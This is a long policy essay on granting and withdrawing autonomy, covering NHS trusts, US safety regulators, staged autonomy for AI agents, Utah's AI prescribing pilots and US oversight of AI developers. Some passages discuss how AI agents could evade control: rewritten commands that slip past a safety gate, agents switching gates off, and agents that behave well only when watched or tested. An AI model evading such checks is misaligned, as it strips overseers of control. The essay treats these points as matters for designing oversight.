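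The officials who imposed the controls had a reasonable defence. The NHS as a whole had to stay within the budget Parliament had voted, and so many trusts were in deficit that demoting a few of the worst would not have been enough.

Blanket control is a seriously flawed substitute for withdrawing autonomy from individual trusts, though. In Harrington's model, a closely watched firm complies because trusted firms get better treatment. Tightening the rules for everyone shrinks that difference, so strong trusts lose a reward they are still earning and weak ones have less reason to improve. Boards also learn that their freedom depends as much on the public finances as on their own conduct, so they are less likely to make plans that rely on it. Blanket control appeals to officials because they don't have to name a failing trust or explain why someone approved it.

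### What the Health Bill would change

The 2026 bill would bring back individual withdrawal, but the power to convert a foundation trust is not yet law. The bill reached the House of Lords in September, and its second reading, the debate on its general principles, was listed for 13 October. Peers then began examining it in detail at committee stage, for which Parliament's page for the *Health Bill* shows a seventh list of amendments on 24 November.

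Conversion would be one of several steps that ministers could take against a failing foundation trust.

| Step | What must have gone wrong | What ministers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Extra licence conditions | The trust's governance is so poor that it will break its licence | Impose specific requirements on the trust |
| Changes to the board | The trust has broken one of those extra conditions | Require it to remove, suspend or replace executive directors, and do so themselves if it refuses |
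| Conversion to an ordinary trust | The trust has broken its licence or another legal requirement | Direct how the trust operates and, for one year, replace its chair or any director |
| Special administration | The trust has failed seriously | Appoint an administrator to run it and recommend what should happen to its services |

Before converting a trust, ministers would have to consider the seriousness of the failure, patients' safety, the quality of services, the trust's finances and how well it is run. They would normally consult the trust and the local bodies that pay for its care. The trust would keep its property, its contracts and its staff's terms of employment, so conversion should cause less of the disruption that Francis feared.

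The legal trigger is broad. The Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* notes that a trust could lose its status for failing to comply with "any requirement imposed on it". A large hospital has so many legal duties that it will probably breach one in most years, so nearly every trust could lose its status under this test. Caroline Johnson, the opposition's health spokesperson, worried that the threat of losing status would discourage trusts from innovating, and that ministers might convert a trust under pressure from local MPs. Ministers must publish guidance on how they will decide, after consulting on it. The guidance will need specific thresholds if boards are to know what would lead to them losing their status.

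Edward Argar, a former health minister, asked why conversion would help, since ordinary NHS trusts fail too. Smyth replied that ministers could give directions to a converted trust, and that the prospect of losing autonomy might push a struggling trust to improve. The government's summary of the *Health Bill* calls this earned autonomy "with a higher price for failure".

A foundation trust may lose quite little by being converted to an ordinary trust. The law firm Browne Jacobson argues in *How the Health Bill fundamentally changes the NHS* that the bill would leave a foundation trust no more independent of ministers than an ordinary trust. That slightly overstates the change, because ministers' general power of direction would apply only to ordinary trusts. But the more control ministers take over all foundation trusts, the less any one of them would lose by being converted.

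Advanced status does not appear in the bill, as Browne Jacobson also notes, so officials can remove it without a parliamentary order or statutory consultation. This makes removing it the more practical of the two penalties, but it also means that advanced trusts can rely only on NHS England's policy documents to know when they might lose it.

### Extra time for advanced trusts

Under those documents, an advanced trust that runs into trouble generally gets more time before officials respond. NHS England reasons that the trust has already shown its leaders are capable, so they should be free to deal with setbacks without spending their time answering questions from the centre. It promises that trusts will keep their freedoms unless there is a "significant fall-off in capability".

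Officials have good reason to be patient before taking autonomy back. Results go up and down for reasons that managers can't control, and a board will not plan a five-year investment around a freedom it could lose after one bad winter. But officials may also use an old assessment to explain away new evidence that the assessment is out of date.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 advanced trusts are well led and 10 are not. In one quarter, 5% of the well-led trusts and 40% of the badly led ones drop to segment 3 of the oversight framework. On average that is 4.5 well-led trusts and 4 badly led ones. A trust that drops therefore has a 47% chance of being badly led, compared with 10% before the drop.

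Suppose officials wait six months, and by then 70% of the well-led trusts have recovered but only 20% of the badly led ones have. About 1.4 well-led trusts and 3.2 badly led ones are still in segment 3, so 70% of those remaining are badly led. Waiting has made the officials' judgement more accurate, but it has also left four badly led trusts alone for half a year.

These invented figures support waiting before intervening, but not before asking questions. A 47% chance of bad leadership easily justifies a phone call, a look at staffing levels and interviews with some senior clinicians. The current rule delays closer monitoring as well as intervention. NHS England could keep the benefits of waiting by looking into every drop immediately and delaying only the intervention.

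The exceptions for serious failures in quality or finance should catch a sudden collapse. They are less likely to catch a slow decline in which no single month looks alarming, or a problem that the board mistakes for a data error, as Mid Staffordshire's board did.

Delay can also weaken deterrence. In Harrington's model, a firm with a compliance cost of 110 complies 29% of the time. If the regulator waits four more periods before moving the firm to the watched group, the firm violates for 14 periods and complies for four, so its compliance falls to 22%. Most hospital managers are not like this firm, but a scheme that covers 200 trusts should allow for a few who are.

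### Workplaces that kept their status after deaths

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could withdraw autonomy from employers and had a clear occasion to do so. Since 1982 it has run the Voluntary Protection Programs, which employers with strong safety systems and low injury rates can apply to join. OSHA takes participating sites off its list for routine inspections, but still investigates deaths, serious accidents and workers' complaints.

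The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the scheme in 2009. It looked at 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's files did not record what its regional offices had done about these sites' membership. Some sites had stayed in the scheme even though inspectors had found serious violations connected with the deaths.

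A death does not prove that a site is badly run, and OSHA might have had good reasons to keep some of these members. But without records, nobody could tell whether OSHA had deliberately kept a site or had failed to make a decision. The auditors told OSHA to document its response to every death, much as KPMG told Monitor to document its decisions not to intervene.

Meanwhile the scheme grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. When an agency presents growth as success, every expulsion counts against it, and staff who are busy admitting new members have less time to review existing ones. NHS England will face the same pressures as 2035 approaches.

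The problem persisted after the audit, and in 2013 the Labor Department's inspector general again concluded that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only exemplary sites remained in the scheme. A simple rule would have helped. After any death at a member site, routine inspections would resume until a named official decided in writing whether the site should keep its exemption.

### Boeing's aircraft certificates

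The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has been more willing to take authority back. It lets qualified manufacturers' employees do some of its work, including checks on new designs. At Boeing, they also issued the airworthiness certificates that new aircraft need before airlines can put them into service. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly.

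Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In November 2019, while the model was still grounded, the FAA told Boeing that FAA inspectors would issue every 737 MAX certificate. In 2022, the FAA also took over certificates for the 787 because of production defects. Boeing's employees kept many of their other delegated tasks.

This step was proportionate, and the FAA could take it without closing Boeing's factories or ending delegation. But the authority it withdrew had little to do with the crashes. Both aircraft dived because flight control software responded to a faulty sensor. The flaw was in the design, so both aircraft would have passed even a perfect check that they matched it. In 2020, Congress separately restricted how far the FAA could delegate decisions about safety-critical design features.

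The final check also had limits as a test of manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. By then the FAA had been issuing all the airworthiness certificates for that model for four years. An inspector who examines a finished aircraft can't see everything that happened during assembly. After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025.

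On 29 September 2025 the FAA began returning some of the certificate work for both models to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly, where the missing bolts might have been noticed.

Having Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks is a clever way to restore Boeing's autonomy. The FAA's inspectors stay in practice, so they could take over Boeing's weeks at short notice. The FAA can also compare the two sets of aircraft by counting the defects that airlines later find in each. This comparison isn't as good as a random one, because Boeing knows whose week it is and might be able to hold a troublesome aircraft back for its own. The FAA could prevent this by choosing at random which aircraft it certifies and telling Boeing only when each one is ready.

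### Why overseers hesitate

Removing a status embarrasses the overseer that granted it. If an overseer demotes an organisation a few months after approving it, people will ask how it passed, but after three years the overseer can blame a decline since approval. Overseers therefore have the strongest motive to delay when their original decision was worst.

The downsides of acting are also easier to see than the downsides of waiting. Demoting a hospital demoralises its staff, alarms local patients and may lead the board to challenge the decision. If officials leave the hospital alone, the patients who come to harm may never know that officials could have stepped in.

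The Health Bill would make this conflict of interest worse. Ministers would appoint foundation trusts' boards, which local governors now do, according to the Nuffield Trust. Ministers would also oversee the trusts and decide which ones to convert. A health secretary who removed a failing board might be dismissing his or her own appointees.

The Care Quality Commission is the obvious counterweight, since it inspects trusts but doesn't grant them any status. Yet the bill would weaken its role in special administration. Argar objected that the commission would lose the power to initiate the appointment of an administrator and would have to recommend one to ministers instead. Smyth pointed out that ministers would have to consult the commission before appointing one.

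Consultation is a poor substitute for the power to start the process, because ministers can listen and then do nothing. One remedy would be to make them publish a reasoned answer to any recommendation to start it within 20 days of receiving the recommendation. The bill already gives them 20 days to decide what to do after an administrator's final report, so the deadline should be manageable.

### Planning withdrawal in advance

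The grounds for withdrawing autonomy are much easier to agree on before anyone knows which organisation will be affected. When an overseer grants a freedom, it should name the events that would put that freedom in question, such as a death, two quarters below a set score or a serious problem reported late. If one of these events occurs, the overseer should have to decide by a fixed date whether to withdraw the freedom, and publish its reasons if it doesn't. Removal needn't be automatic, since that would punish bad luck and encourage organisations to hide bad news.

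Withdrawal should also come in small steps, each aimed at the freedom the organisation has misused. A trust that overspends could lose the right to reinvest its surpluses but keep its lighter planning round. Johnson asked MPs to consider a trust with several hospitals, only one of which is failing. Converting the whole trust would be a clumsy response, and a minister with no gentler option might prefer to do nothing. The extra licence conditions in the bill are useful because they provide a gentler option.

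Someone must be able to suspend a freedom before anyone has proved fault. How much evidence that person needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of suspending a sound organisation and H the harm from failing to suspend an unsound one. If p is the probability that the organisation is unsound, suspension is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so an overseer that waits until fault is more likely than not will act far too late. But the cost stays small only if the suspension is short and the organisation can quickly clear its name, so a suspension should expire after a few weeks unless a second official renews it. California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in 2023 shows that a regulator can act quickly. The official who suspends an organisation should not be the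 one who approved it.

A suspension also requires people who can take the work back. After the Dallas office lost its thrift supervisors, normal supervision took about two years to return. The same difficulty could arise with an AI agent, even though switching off its permissions takes seconds. Suppose a business had ten clerks who each checked 100 invoices a day, and it now employs one to audit a sample of the agent's payments. If it suspends the agent, that clerk will need ten days to check each day's invoices. The business should either keep enough trained staff to handle the urgent payments or arrange to borrow some, and it should occasionally practise handing the work over to them.

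An organisation that loses its autonomy needs a way to earn it back, because that prospect is the main reason watched firms comply in Harrington's model. A route back also makes overseers less reluctant to demote an organisation, because a mistaken demotion does less harm if they can reverse it. When Argar asked how a converted trust could become a foundation trust again, Smyth did not answer. A converted trust could presumably apply like any other NHS trust, but the guidance should specify how long it must wait and which results it must show.

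## Relaxing oversight of AI agents

People often give AI agents more autonomy informally. They approve an agent's actions one at a time until they trust it, then change a setting so that it stops asking. They don't set a test the agent must pass first or a date to review the decision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) documents this habit among users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default the agent asks before each action, but users can let it run without any approvals. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750.

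Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the study did not count the harmful actions each group missed, so it can't show who supervised better. People who had bad experiences may also have given up on the product long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group behind.

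### Certificates and tiers

Researchers have proposed more formal routes to autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defined five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operating the agent at the lowest level to only observing it at the highest. They suggested certificates that would set the highest level at which an agent may work. A certificate would save each business from repeating the same assessment. But an agent's safety also depends on the tools and permissions a business gives it, so a certificate earned in one setting may be of little use in another.

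In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) instead propose granting an agent autonomy separately for each skill. Both work at Pheo, a company that develops controls for agents. The agent first observes, then drafts work in isolation, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally works alone under monitoring. It moves to the next stage only if the share of its outputs needing correction is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. A person must also authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections rise too far.

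Separate tiers for each skill avoid India's mistake of attaching many freedoms to one accreditation grade. Automatic demotion also deals with the reluctance to withdraw autonomy that let failing members stay in the American workplace safety scheme. However, the published formula requires improvement, and an agent that needed no corrections three periods ago cannot improve on that, so a perfect agent would never move up. Weber and Taneja's small trial used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison and another AI model as judge. It measured output quality and did not test whether the promotion rules pick out reliable agents.

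Anthropic made a looser commitment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it said it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. The company set no entry test, so outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping to that aim.

### For and against fewer approvals

The main argument for dropping approvals is that people stop reading them. The risk is also concentrated in a few actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share is typical, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and asks only about the irreversible ones would interrupt someone eight times. (Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see everything its customers did with them, so the figure is rough.)

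Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured the saving in a small experiment. They built a gate that checks each command before an agent runs it, and had an agent install 53 add-ons from a public registry. The gate stopped the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per add-on, and 145 of those stops were for ordinary commands. An operator who let ordinary commands through would have faced about one interruption for every two add-ons, and would still have seen all the dangerous commands the gate recognised.

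The case against relaxing oversight is that supervisors get worse as they do less. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to AI agents. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. They cite developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's judgements, so weaker judgements could produce agents that are harder to supervise.

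Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is uncertain. They also describe users clicking through prompts without paying attention, and they do not defend constant approvals. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and employers to rotate reviewers and maintain their skills.

Anthropic opposes any rule that people must approve every action, and argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Both sides could therefore accept fewer approvals, but they disagree about how well someone who mostly watches can step in. Software favours Anthropic's view because users can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic accepts that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. In those fields, a business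 should test its reviewers before it relies on them to intervene.

### How many clean runs are enough

The Singapore Consensus would let reliable agents work with fewer approvals, but an overseer still has to decide how long a clean record an agent needs first. Taneja and Weber describe ten clean approvals as a common rule. A short calculation shows that ten approvals are weak evidence of reliability.

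Suppose an agent fails with probability ε on each run, and that one run's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N. The overseer looks for the failure rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

A clean record this long would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so the overseer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For a given limit ε, the same equation gives the required number of runs, N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

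| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost none |

An agent with ten clean runs probably doesn't fail a quarter of the time, but ten runs are too few to rule it out. For a long clean record, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

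Taneja and Weber propose requiring more clean runs for actions where they tolerate fewer failures. An agent would need 29 before it could edit documentation on its own, with a tolerated failure rate of 10%, and 149 before it could change important business code, with a tolerated rate of 2%. They concede that their own product still requires ten for every kind of action that can earn autonomy.

Their product also restarts the count after every rejection and lets the agent try again. This undermines the 95% confidence, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. The business should instead decide, before it sees any results, how many runs to count and how many failures to allow. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, it could require 299 runs with no failures or 473 with at most one.

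Taneja and Weber estimate that an agent will need six or seven times as many approvals as the threshold, because the count restarts after each failure. Their estimate assumes the agent fails exactly as often as the operator can tolerate. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would need about 350 runs on average to complete 299 in a row, so good agents need much less reviewing than they estimate.

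### Failures the calculation leaves out

A low failure rate can still produce many failures. If an agent pays 2,000 invoices a month, a rate of 0.1% means two bad payments every month. A business that would accept only one serious error a year would need about 72,000 payments without a serious error, or three years of payments, to support that limit. For serious errors, it is more practical to limit the damage, for example by capping the size of each payment.

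The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose the agent has paid 300 invoices, ten from each of 30 suppliers, and tends to get all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs in each group and r is the correlation within it. If r is 0.5, the 300 invoices count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

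A clean record from ordinary work is weak evidence of how an agent will handle attacks, because a fraudster will look for the kind of invoice it handles worst. It is also weak evidence about an agent that behaves well only while it lacks the freedom to do otherwise, or one that recognises when someone is testing it. More runs of the same kind do not fix either problem. The business needs to test separately whether the agent can be deceived, and it should keep checking the agent's work after granting the new freedom.

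### What the reviewer contributes

Taneja and Weber's gate counts only actions that a person has approved, and promotion then removes that person. They argue that if the reviewer was catching the bad actions, a clean run is evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's.

How far this is true depends on what the business counts. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong payment 4% of the time and a reviewer stops nine out of ten of them. If the business counts only the wrong payments that went out, it will see a failure rate of about 0.4%, which will rise tenfold when the reviewer leaves. If it also counts the proposals that the reviewer rejected or corrected, it will see the full 4%. The gate restarts its count at each rejection, so its record reflects the errors that reviewers catch and is better evidence about the agent than Taneja and Weber suggest.

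The record still leaves out errors that the reviewer misses. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will give any agent a perfect record. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. If a reviewer catches only half of the planted errors, 299 clean runs support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%, and the business needs 598 clean runs to support 1%. Someone must remove any planted error the reviewer misses before money leaves the account.

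Another approach is to assess the agent and its reviewers together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. For each system, it looked for the method of sending doubtful cases to a person that would reach a target accuracy with the least human review, then checked that method on new cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

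A target of 76% would be far too low for most medical decisions, so this is mainly a demonstration of the method. But it shows why accuracy alone is a poor entry test. An agent that can identify its uncertain cases can work with fewer checks than an equally accurate one that can't. Approval should therefore cover the agent and the review process together, so a business that later cuts the share of cases under review has to test the combination again.

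### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a staged release of this kind with patients. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had let the company Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI handles mild to moderate acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, while clinicians handle anything else.

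ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

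The clean-run formula applies only to the serious adverse events. With none among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3.0%, and with none among 500 it could be 0.6%. But two physicians approved the first 100 prescriptions, so those patients reveal little about what happens when the system prescribes alone. If the second stage ends at the 500th patient, only 400 patients will have tested that, and the limit is about 0.75%. (Nolla's chief medical adviser described the second stage to KSL as roughly 500 further patients, which would bring it back to 0.6%.)

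These limits are loose for a cosmetic or mild condition. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a trial of 500 patients would have a 95% chance of finding no serious harm. The trial also cannot detect harm that takes longer than the stages to appear, or a patient with another skin disease who takes the acne treatment and never reports a problem.

The agreement target allows many more errors. A system that disagreed with physicians on 5 of the first 100 prescriptions would pass, although its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. Some disagreements are harmless, because two good physicians may choose different creams. Utah should therefore set a separate, much lower limit for disagreements that could hurt someone. It already has a model in another pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence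 Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes how Doctronic graded its disagreements with clinicians by medical risk. None of the reported cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate".

Nolla's adviser also pointed to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested before launch. If those cases resemble real patients, the tests could reveal common mistakes that a sample of 500 patients would miss. But they cannot show how the system handles patients who leave out part of their history or use the treatment wrongly.

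### Objections to Utah's approach

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that officials had not consulted it, and warned that patients who renew medicines without an assessment could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials did involve members of the board in the acne pilot.

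The following month Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to the staged design itself, warning that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous once a pilot has passed its early stages. This is true, but occasional review can work if it is frequent enough to catch the faults that matter. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100. If a fault affects 1% of prescriptions, the month's sample has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty prescription. If Nolla issues only 100 prescriptions, the physician checks ten at the same rate, and the chance falls to just under 10%. Utah could fix this by requiring a minimum number of reviews each month as well as a percentage.

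The stages should also be longer where mistakes could do more harm. Utah has done this with Legion, a company whose AI system handles prescription renewals and refers patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must approve Legion's first 250 cases, with over 98% agreement, and review the next 1,000 after the fact, with over 99% agreement, before the pilot moves to monthly random checks.

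Utah has at least avoided the school inspectorate's mistake of setting no end date. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from launch and limits it to the activities in its approved proposal, which can change only if all parties sign. Officials also seem willing to hold a company back, because Doctronic was still in its first stage after about three months. By then nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but an outside team had found ways a determined user might misuse the system, which ordinary patients would probably never have revealed.

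### Copies, updates and new tasks

When one hospital trust or school fails, most of the others carry on. But copies of an AI agent share the same model, so a new invoice format or a malicious instruction could cause thousands of them to fail in the same week. Even when an agent has a good record, a developer or large business should therefore extend autonomy to a small share of copies first and wait before extending it to the rest.

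Shared models also let businesses pool their records. Ten businesses with 300 clean runs each would together have 3,000, enough to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. This works only if they use the same version of the agent for similar tasks with similar instructions, and if every business reports its failures honestly.

One version's record can be poor evidence about the next, as the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. But if every update resets the record, a business has only the time between updates to build a new one. A business that processes 100 invoices a month and receives a new model every three months will see about 300 runs from each version, so its own records can never support a limit much below 1%. It could pool its data with others or keep the old version for longer, although the old version may have faults that the new one fixes.

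The business can recover some of the lost evidence by having the new version process the last 3,000 invoices overnight, without sending any money, and comparing the results with the correct payments. A serious error would be a good reason to reject the update, but a clean result is less conclusive because the agent may recognise the test and the old invoices won't include new kinds of fraud. The new version should therefore start one stage below the old one and be promoted based on its live work. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour just as much, so they should trigger the same test.

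An agent can also become less reliable without being updated if its tasks change. In their trial, Weber and Taneja switched a professional-advice agent to a new topic. Its average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but its scores for practical next steps and for staying within safe limits fell to 0.770 and 0.870. An overseer who watched only the average could easily have missed this. Nolla's adviser hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in treating infections such as influenza. Good results with adults' acne would be weak evidence that the service could do either well, so each extension should begin again with physicians approving every prescription.

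Agents are easier to oversee than institutions in two respects. A business can run hundreds of tests on an agent again every night, while a school inspection takes days and disrupts lessons. The business can also stop an agent at once, provided it has kept enough staff to take over. Permissions for agents can therefore be much shorter than the five years NHS England allows advanced trusts, at little extra cost.

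### A ladder for an invoice agent

The stages below are for a business that pays about 2,000 invoices a month. Before it starts, the business should define what counts as a serious error, such as paying the wrong supplier or overpaying by more than £100. The numbers are illustrative, and a business with more to lose from a wrong payment should require a longer record before relaxing oversight.

| Stage | Entry | Human checks | Expiry | Withdrawal |
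|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent practises on past invoices | Staff have limited its permissions | Staff compare every result with the correct payment | When the model changes | None needed, since no money moves |
| 2. The agent proposes payments | 299 past invoices with no serious error, and a separate test with fraudulent invoices | A person approves every payment, and a manager plants occasional errors | Three months | A serious error returns it to stage 1 |
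| 3. The agent pays up to £500 alone | A month of live proposals, at least 299, with no serious error, and more if reviewers miss planted errors | A person reviews every payment within a week | Three months | A serious error returns it to stage 2 the same day |
| 4. The agent pays up to £500 with sampled checks | 2,995 payments at stage 3 with no serious error | A person reviews a random 10% each month, and never fewer than 200 payments | Six months | A serious error returns it to stage 2, and minor errors in over 2% of the sample return it to stage 3 |

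When a permission expires, the agent should drop one stage unless a named manager renews the permission. Before renewing it, the manager should rerun the saved tests and read the latest reviews. If the model changes while the agent is at stage 3 or 4, the agent moves down one stage once it has passed the tests on old invoices, and its count starts again.

At 2,000 payments a month, the agent would need about six weeks at stage 3 to reach stage 4. A business with 100 invoices a month would need two and a half years, so it would probably stay at stage 3. This matters little, because one person can easily review 100 payments a month.

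With the minimum sample of 200, the business has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of payments within a month, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. It therefore has to keep using supplier complaints and bank reconciliation to find errors at every stage, and staff should count those errors the same way as errors from the sample.

An agent should never take some actions unattended, because even one failure would be unacceptable and no number of clean runs can rule one out. These actions include changing a supplier's bank details, deleting financial records, raising its own spending limit and altering the logs that reviewers use. A mistaken change to bank details or a mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo, while raising the limit or altering the logs would weaken the checks on everything else the agent does. Taneja and Weber put 13 of their 33 types of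 action in this category, including deleting data and reading stored passwords.

The business also has to enforce the list, which is harder than writing it. In Taneja and Weber's experiment, the agent attempted a forbidden action while installing 23 of the 53 add-ons, and the gate stopped it every time. But when they rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways, the gate recognised only 52% of them on average. It missed every case in which the agent would download a program in one step and run it in another. An agent with enough access to the computer could also switch the gate off.

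A gate is therefore a useful second defence, but the business should first deny the agent the means to do harm. It could ask its bank to accept new supplier details only from a staff account that the agent cannot use. The agent could still propose a change, and an employee would confirm it by calling the supplier on a number the business already had.

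## Relaxing oversight of AI developers

A business that lets an AI agent pay invoices on its own can withdraw that permission at any time. Governments have much less control over the companies that build AI models. In the United States, most of what developers do at their overseers' request is voluntary, so the government has few duties it could lift as a reward for good performance.

### What the US government could relax

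On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), agencies use classified tests to decide which models the order covers, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

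Cooperation soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public could not use them until July. Two weeks after the controls were applied, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it widely in July after officials gave the go-ahead. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but it quotes OpenAI's own statement about the request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the action against Anthropic as arbitrary, because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for calling a model too dangerous.

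The framework that followed is secret. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the rules, but it did not disclose the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it. It excludes open models, which anyone can download (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

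Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a further promise on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a developer should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

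Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But the federal government has few requirements it could relax as a reward. NHS England could reward a children's hospital in Liverpool because it already controlled what the hospital did with its surpluses. If US officials rewarded a careful developer by asking for ten days of access instead of 30, they would only be shortening a request that the developer could legally refuse.

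Their real leverage is the threat of more export controls. Developers have little reason to rely on a promise not to impose these controls if they don't know what would trigger them. Hospital boards, similarly, used their freedoms only when they expected them to last. A proper baseline would need an act of Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without some statutory authority.

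### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have agreed to give outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

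OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. One of them, Apollo Research, assessed GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage, and compared it with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release versions. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to host assessors from METR, Apollo and two other organisations, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

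Before METR's team moved into Anthropic, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not restrain the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

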